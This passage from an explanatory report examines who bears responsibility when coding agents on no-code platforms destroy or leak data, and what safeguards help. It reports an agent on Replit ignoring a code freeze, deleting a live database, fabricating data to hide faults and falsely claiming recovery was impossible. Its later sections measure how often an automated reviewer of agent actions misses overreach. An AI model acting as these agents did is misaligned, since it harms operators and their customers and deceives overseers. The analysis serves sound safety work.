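But the control-room staff were employees who hadn't chosen the reactor and didn't own the electricity it produced. An operator on Lovable or Replit usually chose the tool, decided what to build and keeps any profit, which makes them more like the plant's owner than its staff. It is therefore right to hold them responsible for running a business on unchecked software.

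But a person can choose a tool and profit from it without learning what its commands do. Elish includes consumers as well as workers among the people at risk, and worries that blaming the user can hide the role of others who have as much control or more. By that test, the concept fits the individual approval quite well. The operator can only answer yes or no, while the platform's engineers control which commands can reach live data, what the prompt displays and what happens by default. The concept fits even better when the operator is an assistant whose boss told them to build the booking page, since they neither chose the tool nor profit from it.

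The July 2025 deletion on Replit shows how blame can shift to an operator and then back to the system. Jason Lemkin, a software investor and chief executive, had told the agent to make no changes, but it erased his live database anyway. The Stack suggested that he had failed to read the manual, which described how to restore an earlier version. He had instead believed the agent's message that the deletion was irreversible, another case of a system giving the person in charge false information.

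Replit did not blame Lemkin for the deletion. Its chief executive called it unacceptable and, as California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports, promised a refund. This isn't strong evidence about how platforms treat ordinary operators, because Lemkin had a large audience and hadn't approved the deletion. A bakery owner who clicked "yes" would find it much harder to persuade anyone that they weren't at fault.

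### The EU's rules on competent overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act seems well suited to this problem. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

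Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An employer couldn't meet this requirement by asking someone to click "Approve" on actions they don't understand.

Vibe-coding platforms mostly fall outside both articles, because the duties cover only high-risk systems. Under the Act, these are systems for certain uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Building software is not one of the listed uses. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities.

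The rules are more likely to apply to an app that an operator builds. If a recruiter who cannot program builds a tool that uses a language model to rank job applicants, then offers it to other firms, the tool would probably count as high-risk. The recruiter could count as its provider, with a duty to design it for effective oversight. Base44 already makes customers responsible for complying with the rules on high-risk uses. The recruiter would then have the heaviest legal duties despite understanding the software least.

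None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

For now, Articles 14 and 26 are mainly useful for comparison. European lawmakers decided that, where the stakes are high, a human overseer needs competence as well as the means to intervene. This makes it harder to argue that an approval counts as oversight no matter who gives it. It doesn't show that every app needs a trained overseer, since most apps can't deny anyone a job or a loan.

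### Data loss under EU product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may matter more to some operators. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it to a coding agent. It treats software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. Injured people must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but they don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

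EU product liability law will expressly cover the destruction or corruption of data for the first time. It makes a large exception for data used for professional purposes, even if the person also used it privately. Only natural persons can claim, not companies. The table applies these rules to invented cases, assuming that a defect in the platform caused the loss.

| Lost data | Could someone claim? |
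|---|---|
| A family's homework chart | Probably |
| A bakery's order history | No, because the bakery used it professionally |
| One contact list for friends and a side business | No, because part of the use was professional |
| Private photos that customers stored in a small firm's app | Perhaps the customers could, but the firm could not |

The exception excludes most of the operators with the most to lose, since the platforms recruit entrepreneurs and small businesses. The last case is the least certain. The customers might also be able to claim against the firm, because someone who markets an app under their own name can count as its manufacturer. An operator who cannot claim for their own lost data because they are a professional could therefore still be liable for other people's lost data.

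If a private user does have a claim, its success would depend largely on what counts as a defect. A product is defective when it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the company presented it and the specific needs of its intended users. Advertising that a product needs no technical knowledge could therefore count against the platform. A court might decide that an agent able to erase live data after one unreadable prompt is acceptable in a tool for database administrators but defective in one for parents and shop owners. According to the directive's preamble, a warning alone doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe.

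The platform would presumably reply that the user approved the deletion. Courts may reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. Whether clicking "yes" is a fault should depend on what the prompt displayed. Someone who approves "Permanently delete all photos" has been careless, but it's much harder to fault someone who approves `npm run db:push` on a platform that told them they needn't understand code. National courts will have to decide, and they may reach different conclusions.

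The contract wouldn't protect the platform here, because under the directive a company can't exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. Base44's rule about business use wouldn't necessarily defeat a parent's claim either, since the claim depends on how the family actually used the data. A good backup might defeat it, because according to the directive's preamble, people who can recover their data at no cost have not necessarily suffered a material loss.

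The directive's rule on data doesn't cover leaks, so it wouldn't help with the one-line change that let every signed-in user see the invoices. Leaks fall under data protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Under that regulation, the business that decides why and how to use people's data is normally responsible to them, even if a supplier's software exposed the data. Replit makes the user responsible for complying with the regulation, which largely repeats the law's default.

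### Claims in the United States

American operators have to rely more on the contract. Courts generally enforce terms that a person accepted without reading, but they can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, meaning extremely one-sided and obtained unfairly. A liability limit of 12 months' fees is common in software contracts, and a business customer would probably struggle to show that it is unconscionable.

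The advertising may be a better target. Federal law prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has long held that accurate fine print doesn't necessarily cure a misleading headline. But "no code required" is literally true, since people do build working apps without writing any. The Commission would have to argue that the slogan also implies people who can't program can use the product safely, and a platform would dispute that.

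Many disputes may never reach a judge. Base44 sends most claims to private arbitration unless the customer opts out within 30 days, and ConductAtlas reports that Replit added a similar requirement in August. Lovable sends disputes to Delaware's courts but, like Base44, bars class actions. Someone who has lost a few hundred dollars' worth of data has little reason to bring a case alone. These clauses may therefore delay a clear ruling on how an approval affects who is responsible.

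### The case for leaving the loss with the operator

The platforms have a reasonable case, because only the operator knows what the app is for. An engineer at Replit can't tell from a database whether 4,000 rows are a year's orders or leftover test data, or whether a list of names should be public. Replit argues this about fixing faults in an app, saying the user is "the only one who knows what 'fixed' means in your context".

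A platform subscription costs far less than hiring a programmer, partly because it doesn't include the programmer's care and insurance. If platforms had to pay for every lost business, they would raise prices for everyone or turn away people who can't program. Many of those people would rather have a cheap, risky tool than none. An operator who knew the platform would cover any loss might also take less care.

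Backups are the most practical argument for giving the operator some of the responsibility. Someone who can't judge a SQL command may still be able to click "Export" every Friday, and they know better than the platform how much harm losing a week's data would do. But backups only help if the platform makes exporting easy and the operator knows how to restore the data, and they don't protect against leaks.

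These arguments support holding operators responsible for what they can know and do, but not for recognising a destructive command. Economists who study accident law often ask who could have prevented a loss at the lowest cost. The platform is usually the answer for a destructive command, because one change by its engineers can protect every user, whereas thousands of operators would each have to learn to read SQL. The operator is usually the answer for a misunderstanding about who should see the invoices, because they could have explained this in the request.

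The argument that operators accept a cheap tool's risks is weaker, because it assumes they know the risks. They probably know that the app may have faults, but it's less clear they know that a single "yes" could erase their live data, or that they may owe the platform money for something its agent did without asking. Most of that information is in the terms, while the platforms advertise how little operators need to know. A company that wants to rely on informed acceptance could put the main risks on the sign-up page, in the same plain language it uses to sell the product.

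Even a fully informed operator cannot accept these risks for the customers, who never saw the prompt and were not charged less because there was no programmer.

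## Hard limits and reversible changes

In July 2025, an agent on Replit erased a live database with records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. Jason Lemkin, who was directing the agent, had told it to change nothing without his permission and hadn't approved the deletion. The people in the records had no say in how the agent worked. Replit responded by restricting what its agent can do, which works even if the operator can't read the agent's commands.

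### The deletion on Replit

Lemkin runs SaaStr, a business community for founders of software companies. Fortune called his project a software engineer's experiment, but in SaaStr's *I Vibe Coded 10 Apps Used Almost a Million Times* he calls himself a "non-developer" without a traditional engineering background, and he presumably knows his own background best. But he wasn't a typical beginner, because he invests in software companies and had already spent more than 100 hours on the app.

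The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows the project through his public posts. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood, although three and a half days of building had cost him $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly subscription. A day later he complained that the agent was making up data and reports to hide faults, and he then found that Replit had deleted his database.

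When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run database commands without permission. One of his instructions had read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Another told the agent to show every proposed change before making it, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). Lemkin had in effect tried to create an ask-before-acting mode by typing instructions into the chat.

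The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. A model generates such an explanation after the event, as it does any other text, so it is weak evidence of the cause. Outsiders can't check it because, as The Stack notes, Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development.

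The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may explain the error. Someone who trusted the agent's answer could easily have given up on data they could still recover.

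### A request and a limit

Lemkin's freeze was only a request, because nothing outside the model checked whether the next command violated it. In 56 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of these, the surrounding software had dropped the instruction when it shortened a long conversation to make room, so even a better model could not have followed it.

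Repeating the instruction didn't help either. SaaStr says it gave eleven warnings in capital letters. On 20 July, Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze on platforms like Replit, and seconds later the agent broke his freeze again.

A hard limit works even if the operator doesn't notice the command, understand it or answer a prompt. For example, if an agent connects to a database with a password that only allows reading, the database rejects a deletion whatever the model writes.

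Masad soon announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically, improve its restore tools and add a planning mode in which the agent can't change the code. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separation was first released in beta. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze, presumably because the agent can edit again as soon as someone leaves that mode.

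Operators can't easily tell from looking at a product whether a limit is enforced or is only an instruction to the model. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists user reports of Claude Code editing a file and running destructive commands in its plan mode, and one user concluded that the mode relied entirely on instructions to the model. These are individual complaints, and Anthropic may have fixed the faults since. But a user choosing plan mode would have seen the same label whether or not the software enforced the mode's restrictions.

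### Deletions that people approved

Lemkin never saw an approval prompt, so his case can't show what happens when an operator approves the wrong thing. No well-documented incident from 2025 or 2026 appears to involve a person who can't program approving a deletion and then losing data they needed.

The closest case in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* is a Reddit user who described repeatedly approving `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, without reading the prompts. The agent was deleting configuration files. But the user was programming alongside the agent, so they could probably read code.

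In other cases there was no approval. Two reports describe Antigravity, Google's coding tool, erasing a user's D: drive. In one, the user had only asked the agent to clear a project's cache. The other attributes the deletion to mishandled quotation marks in the command, and says that a setting for running "safe" commands automatically had bypassed approval. In another report, Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on people's files, copied empty placeholders for documents stored in iCloud and then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents. It isn't clear whether the user approved either step. All of these accounts come from public posts, so the details depend largely on what users and commentators wrote.

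The lack of cases suggests that clearer prompts would have prevented few of the best-known losses, because the operator either saw no prompt or had stopped reading prompts. It doesn't show that approval prompts work, since app builders rarely display one before a deletion.

### Separate databases

Replit separates the development and published databases through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which contains the address and password an app uses to connect to its database. The setting has one value in the editor, where the agent works, and another in the published app. If the agent runs `npm run db:push`, the command should therefore reach only the development database.

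Earlier, operators had to set up separate databases themselves. In *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, a discussion on Replit's forum, a user reported that the agent deleted their existing database while they were trying to do this. The user recovered it but gave up on the separation. The post is unverified, but it illustrates why a safeguard that people have to build themselves won't help many operators who can't program.

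The automatic version still leaves operators some decisions. They have to confirm renames when they publish, and some can choose whether to copy the development data into the new live database. Replit warns that this data may include test accounts and sample records, which most people would recognise by looking. Other warnings are harder to judge. For example, a new rule that every customer must have a different email address can cause trouble if two customers already share one.

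The separation also protects only the database that Replit manages. An app may use an outside database, with its address and password stored among the project's secrets, and the agent could presumably change that one. Replit suggests that operators check for this without code by looking in the production database for something they recently created in the live app, such as an order. If it isn't there, the app may be keeping its data somewhere else.

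Some operators would rather not have the protection. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, another forum discussion, a user called the separate databases "a little annoying" and asked how to go back. One reply suggested pointing the published app at the development database, which would give the agent access to live data again. That workaround may no longer work, but a separation that operators can undo this way is not a very hard limit.

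Older apps were also slow to benefit. Some copies of apps shared a database with the original until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026. Replit's *Shared database migration* includes a command for people who had to move their data by hand, `pg_restore --clean --if-exists`, which deletes matching tables before restoring them from a saved file. These operators might therefore have had to run the kind of command they can't judge to get the safer arrangement.

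Better separation would still leave a more basic gap, because the published app needs permission to change live data so that customers can place orders. If the agent writes a "Delete my account" button that deletes everyone's account, and the operator publishes it, the app will use that permission to do so when a customer presses the button. A test copy reveals this fault only if somebody presses the button and then checks the other accounts.

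Lovable refuses by default to drop or rename columns, but this doesn't cover a command that deletes every row, because that command leaves the table's structure intact.

### Getting the data back

Lemkin's rollback recovered his live data, presumably because the editor and the published app used the same database. With separate databases, rolling back to a checkpoint no longer affects live data. Replit's *Data recovery* describes other tools for that, and Replit also keeps a removed database for a week:

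| What went wrong | Remedy | Time limit | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent broke the code or the development data | Roll back to a checkpoint | Any checkpoint the agent created | Choose the checkpoint |
| The live data is wrong or missing | Restore to a point in time | 7 days by default | Choose the date and time |
| The same, if daily backups were already on | Restore a backup | 7 to 28 days, depending on plan and settings | Choose a backup and type "restore" |
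| Someone removed the whole live database | Ask support to recover it | 7 days | Supply the project's address and the time of removal |

Replit turns on point-in-time restore by default, which helps people who would not think to turn it on themselves. It keeps a continuous history of the live database and can restore the database to its state at any second within the retention window. The operator can shorten that window or turn the feature off, perhaps to save on storage.

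Choosing which second to restore to can be difficult. Suppose a bakery's app loses its customers' phone numbers at noon on Monday, and the owner notices on Thursday. Restoring the database to 11:59 on Monday brings back the numbers but erases every order since then, including cakes that customers paid for on Tuesday. Replit warns that after a restore the operator can go further back but not forward, so the owner should save a copy of the recent orders first. If the owner notices after eight days, the default history no longer reaches back far enough.

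Restoring lost data does not change the app's code. If a faulty button deleted the data, the owner also has to roll back the code and publish it again, or the next customer who presses the button may delete the data again.

Most victims seem to notice the harm quickly. In cases where it was known whether and when users noticed, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that they noticed immediately in 83%, noticed later in 10%, and remained unaware in 8%. However, people rarely report damage they haven't noticed, and many of these users were programmers. An operator who only looks at the finished app would probably take longer to notice.

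Rollback tools don't help someone who doesn't know they exist, or who believes an agent that says they won't work. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. In SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, he advises people to learn their platform's rollback system particularly well. People who can't program could realistically do this by practising on a project that doesn't matter. A platform could also display its restore options whenever a large amount of data disappears, so users don't have to ask the agent.

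### Narrow credentials and private defaults

A credential is a password or key that lets a program use a service, and a narrow credential allows only what the task needs. An agent that draws a sales chart needs to read the orders but not delete them. A read-only credential prevents it from deleting them, so the operator doesn't need to supervise each command.

Someone still has to create the restricted credential. An operator who can't program may well paste in the master key instead, because that stops the error messages. Platforms can avoid this by setting up the restricted connection themselves, as Replit did with its read-only copy of the live data.

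Default access rules can protect an app's users in a similar way. Many databases offer row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each person may see. The faulty line of code from earlier shows invoices to everyone who signs in. If only administrators can read the invoice table, and the app passes the signed-in user's identity to the database, other users would see an empty page.

The operator still has to decide who should see what. They can describe these rules in plain language and test them by signing in as an ordinary customer and looking for anything that customer shouldn't see. But an agent may loosen a rule to get rid of an error, possibly without asking.

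Unsafe defaults are a problem because many people never change them. Superblocks' *Is Replit Safe in 2026?* says exposure on Replit usually starts with public projects and with secrets written in the code. Superblocks sells a competing platform, so it has an interest in making Replit look risky. Still, a platform can prevent both problems more reliably than an operator who doesn't know what a secret looks like in code.

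### Checks before publishing and expert review

An automatic check can examine code that the operator can't read. Plushcap's *Replit Safe Vibe Coding*, a summary of a Replit post, describes a security scan that runs before publishing and uses Semgrep, which searches code for known kinds of mistakes. Lushbinary's *Replit Security Agent* (2026) reports that Replit had combined Semgrep with a privacy scanner and a language model by April 2026.

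Scanning tools can find problems such as a password left in the code. They can't determine whether customers should see each other's names, which is fine in a club directory but harmful in a clinic's booking system. An app that passes the scan may still reveal private data, so the operator has to test for this separately.

New flaws also turn up after an app goes live. Plushcap (2026) reports that Replit checks newly published security flaws against the packages each project uses. Users who have switched on automatic patches get an email with a link, and can apply the patch and republish in two clicks. Users who can't program can't judge the patch, but approving it is usually sensible because the alternative is to keep a known flaw. The feature is off by default, so the people who know least about security are probably the least likely to have it.

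A qualified person can find problems that a scanner misses, provided the operator explains what the app is for. Lemkin recommends hiring a strong developer with security experience to review everything once an app is in use. In the same guide, SaaStr says most developers don't want to take over vibe-coded apps, and firms that specialise in them are rare and expensive.

A single review can soon go out of date. SaaStr, for example, updated its own site 22 times in 17 days. At a hypothetical $100 per update, reviewing all of those changes would cost $2,200. An operator could save money by paying for one full review before the app holds real data, and then only for reviews of changes to sign-in, access rules, payments or the database's structure. The platform would have to identify those changes, since an operator can't be sure that a request to "tidy up the account page" won't also change sign-in.

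### Holding changes until the end

The researchers who analysed the 290 reports also built YoloFS, a system that sits between an agent and the computer's files and delays the effects of the agent's changes. When the agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate area and leaves the original untouched. The agent sees the files as if the change had gone through, so it can carry on with the task.

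At the end, the user gets a list of the files that the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. Only the user can commit the changes, which applies them to the real files, or abort the session and discard them. The user can also leave the changes waiting, which gives someone who doesn't understand them time to find help.

YoloFS also saves a snapshot after every command, which let Claude Code undo the hidden damage in 8 of the 11 small projects described earlier. In one, a supposed code checker deleted two files. Claude Code judged this unusual for such a tool and restored the previous snapshot.

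In the other three projects, the agent accepted the damage. One script copied the app's source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent treated as a normal part of putting an app online. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts all 11 projects as protected because the real files were still intact when the agent finished. But to keep them intact in these three, a person would have had to reject changes that Claude Code had just accepted. The results show that agents can often correct damage once they see it, but no people took part in the test, so it doesn't show whether users would catch the rest.

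YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 simple file tasks, it averaged 0.4 permission prompts per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code without it, and both completed at least 98% of the tasks. Codex also averaged 0.4. These counts include only interruptions that hold up the agent, so they exclude the final review.

YoloFS is a research system for Linux and only covers files, so it wouldn't have saved Lemkin's database. Replit applies a similar idea to databases in its test copy of an app.

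### Whether an operator can judge the list

A list of changes has a big advantage over an approval prompt because it shows effects that have already happened in the staged copy, so users don't have to predict what `python3 setup.py` will do. They can understand an entry such as "Deleted: wedding speech.docx" without any programming knowledge.

The example list in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* is much harder to judge. One entry is a new line in `~/.ssh/authorized_keys`, which would allow an attacker to log in to the computer. Another is a script, `evil.sh`, being renamed to `~/.bashrc`, a file that runs automatically when the user opens a command window. A real attacker would presumably give the script a less suspicious name, and then an operator who can't program would have no reason to object to either entry.

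In all three cases that the agent got wrong, an operator would have to know that a folder called `src` usually holds an app's source code, or that the new settings in `config.json` are wrong for this project, to reject the changes. A programmer would probably spot the missing folder immediately.

Even a list of familiar files can mislead its reader. In the Cowork case, a list of names would have shown 110 new documents in one folder and 110 documents with the same names gone from another, just as a successful move would. An owner who knew every document could still have approved the change, unless the list also showed that the new files were empty.

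The list of changes can also be too long for anyone to read. In one performance test, YoloFS committed more than 100,000 files from a large programming project. Software has to group that many entries, and whoever designs the grouping largely decides what the operator notices.

No published experiment appears to have tested such lists on people who can't program. They would probably do best with a summary of consequences and a few real examples, such as "4,112 customers will lose their phone numbers", followed by the names of three of those customers. Software can produce this summary by comparing the database before and after the change, so it doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. The summary would still have to mention less visible changes, such as a new rule about who can read the invoices, because the business staff in Virk and Liu's study were worse at noticing omissions than errors.

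### What nobody can undo

Checkpoints and staged changes work by keeping the old version, which doesn't help once another person has received a message, a payment or a secret.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 40% of the reports with known recoverability involved permanent data loss, which was total in 23% and partial in 17%. Recovery was easy in 31% and took substantial effort in 29%. These figures come from coding agents working on users' own machines, and someone who restores a file in a minute is unlikely to post about it, so they don't show how often operators on a hosted platform would lose data for good. Backups could have made many of the lost files recoverable, but they can't undo a password leak.

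| What happened | What the operator can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent revealed a secret key | Replace the key | Whatever someone copied or did with the old one |
| The app showed invoices to strangers | Close the access | The strangers have seen the invoices |
| The agent emailed every customer | Send a correction | The customers have the first email |
| The agent paid the wrong person | Ask for the money back | The recipient may refuse |

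Separate databases don't prevent these harms. If the development copy contains customers' real addresses and a working key for an email service, a test message goes to real customers.

The limit has to apply before the agent acts. YoloFS can ask for permission when a program tries to read a protected file, and it denies access if the user doesn't answer in time. A platform could hold outgoing emails for an hour so that users can cancel them before they are sent. It could also set a daily maximum for payments that the agent cannot raise.

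Approval prompts can also help with irreversible actions, because many of them are easy to describe. An operator doesn't need to read code to answer "Send this email to 1,206 people?" or "Pay $4,000 to this account?", and Yan's participants were fairly good at judging descriptions like these. A request to read `.env` would be harder to judge, because someone who can't program may not know that projects often keep their passwords in that file. The platform should therefore block access to it by default.

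## Letting a model review the actions

A platform's engineers know in advance that a password file is sensitive, so the platform can protect it by default. They can't list every harmful command an agent might write, so automated review has a second model judge each action as it comes up. Much of the public evidence concerns Anthropic's version, auto mode, which began in March 2026 as an optional feature of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a "middle path" between frequent prompts and no permission checks.

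On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already chosen another default kept it. Newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan.

### Which actions the reviewer checks

Many actions never reach the reviewer. The agent can read files and edit most files in the project folder without review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* justifies this on the grounds that programmers can inspect such edits later with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. Claude Code also applies the user's rules before any review, so it refuses a command on the "deny" list and asks the user about one on the "ask" list. In auto mode, it ignores very broad "allow" rules, such as one allowing any command that starts Python. A few actions never get automatic approval in any mode. According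 to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, these include recognised commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory.

The reviewer judges most of the remaining actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that favours blocking. In Anthropic's tests, this stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. It then reconsiders each flagged action with step-by-step reasoning. This second stage reduced the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

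The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that an agent can't argue the reviewer into a bad decision. It left out the output because files and web pages may contain planted instructions. (A separate filter scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.)

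With this design, if the agent looks up a job on a shared computer and then cancels it, the reviewer can't tell whether the job number came from the lookup or the agent made it up. Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer only the actions, without the user's messages. That version caught the most overreach but also blocked actions users had clearly asked for.

The reviewer compares the action with a list of dangerous kinds of action and with what the user requested. By default it blocks actions that change the structure of a production database, irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session, or send sensitive data to outside services. A request that merely relates to the action doesn't authorise it. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and the reviewer blocked the agent when it tried to use a role with full administrative control.

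### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, usually just the name of a rule, and an instruction to find a safer approach. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to approval prompts. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode turns back on. If the reviewer returns no decision, Claude Code does not run the action.

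Users can also lift some blocks by writing a message, but it has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch, or line of work, in a project's code. "You can force-push" doesn't lift the block because it doesn't name the branch.

The reviewer also treats a user's instruction not to do something, such as "wait until I review before deploying", as a reason to block. Jason Lemkin's code freeze on Replit had no such second check. But the reviewer rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, so the instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. The reviewer presumably also can't enforce it on file edits that skip review. A "deny" rule is more reliable, though the user has to know which commands to put in it.

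OpenAI's Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Auto-review normally reviews only requests that reach outside the agent's workspace. A research system called CARE applies fixed rules first and uses a model only for unclear cases. The model in Yan's experiment only filtered out routine prompts.

### Anthropic's evidence that it beats manual approval

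In the experiment where testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Both allowed the remaining 110. Requiring approval from both the tester and the model would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The model did as well late in a session as early on.

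Anthropic reports no false refusal rate for this experiment. In a separate test, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the company's own employees, so it doesn't refuse everything. But the planted commands were "clearly dangerous", which probably made them easier to catch for a reviewer that works from a list of dangerous actions.

The other main comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. Anthropic's safety systems had flagged these sessions, and the account holders had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained unrequested harm at that level or above, compared with 2.4% of those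 in auto mode.

These figures don't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval because they were working on live systems, where mistakes are more serious, and the comparison would then overstate the benefit of auto mode. It would understate the benefit if careful people preferred manual approval.

The restriction to flagged sessions causes a separate problem. Suppose Anthropic's systems flag every harmful session but also flag many harmless ones, and do so more often in auto mode, perhaps because a blocked command attracts attention. The numbers in this table are invented:

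| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 24 | 24 |
| Flagged sessions | 381 | 1,000 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Both modes are equally dangerous in this example, yet the percentages exactly match the published ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode or what triggered the flags, so readers can't rule out this possibility.

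The grading also adds some uncertainty, because the announcement describes no check of the model's grades against human judgement, and a model can only grade harm that appears in the record. Since the same model graded both groups, its errors would distort the comparison only if they affected one mode more than the other. Anthropic could get much better evidence by assigning the mode at random. A reasonable substitute would be to compare sessions shortly before and after the August change of default, among people who had never chosen a mode.

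Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack the agents with planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against its recent models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with permission checks switched off, so this test provides little evidence of how much the reviewer adds. Review made a larger difference in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

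### Why other tests found many more misses

Anthropic's earlier figures were less favourable. The reviewer allowed about nine of 52 real attempts by agents to do something dangerous that went beyond the request, which gives the 17% miss rate. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes without mentioning that it could overwrite the project's history.

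An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a much higher rate. The researchers gave Claude Code, running in auto mode, 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a shared computer system, restart services or clear out stored files. For each request, they decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to touch. A model then judged each of the agent's 253 changes against that list, and a human checker agreed with the model on 44 of 50.

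| Test | Bad actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: commands planted in the testers' sessions | 116 of 1,053 (11%) | Not reported |
| Anthropic: real overreach | About 9 of 52 (17%) | 0.4% of 10,000 other actions |
| Ji and colleagues: changes the reviewer checked | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| Ji and colleagues: all changes | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

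Among the changes it checked, the reviewer blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, which is no better than refusing at random. The 32% may be too high, because the agent often retried a blocked command and each attempt was counted separately.

The two sets of results differ mostly because the cases differ. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues made permitted and forbidden items look nearly identical. In one task, the agent was allowed to cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`. A reviewer that doesn't receive the agent's lookup results is unlikely to identify which job the agent was allowed to cancel.

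The researchers' overall rate also includes changes that never reached the reviewer. Of the 115 misses, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, nearly all from the task of clearing out stored files. The agent often couldn't find the usual command, so it edited the file that held the records. It wasn't trying to avoid review. Anthropic exempts such edits because it assumes the folder mainly holds code that a programmer will look at later. That assumption fails for a shop owner who keeps a customer list in the project and never looks at its history.

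Ji and colleagues regard their results as a stress test that doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, and that seems right. Neither result measures how often the reviewer misses something in ordinary use. The tests also covered different versions of the system, so the drop from 17% to 11% in Anthropic's figures doesn't show that the reviewer improved.

### Reviewing the effects of a command

A reviewer that judges only the text of a command, such as `python3 setup.py`, can't tell what the code will do any more than a programmer can. Wu and colleagues measured this problem by extending the earlier set of small projects in which an ordinary operation secretly damages files. They paired each of their 102 dangerous tasks with a safe version that had the same request and command but ran harmless code. In auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers used other companies' models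 as both the agent and the reviewer, so the result reflects the design of auto mode more than the quality of Anthropic's models.

Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container with no network access before deciding whether to keep the result. Software records what the command did, such as deleting a file or reading a password, and produces a short report. A reviewer model compares the report with the user's request. If the model allows the command, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

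In one task, the user asked the agent to run `make migrate`, which was supposed to update a database but also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and its reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part the user needed.

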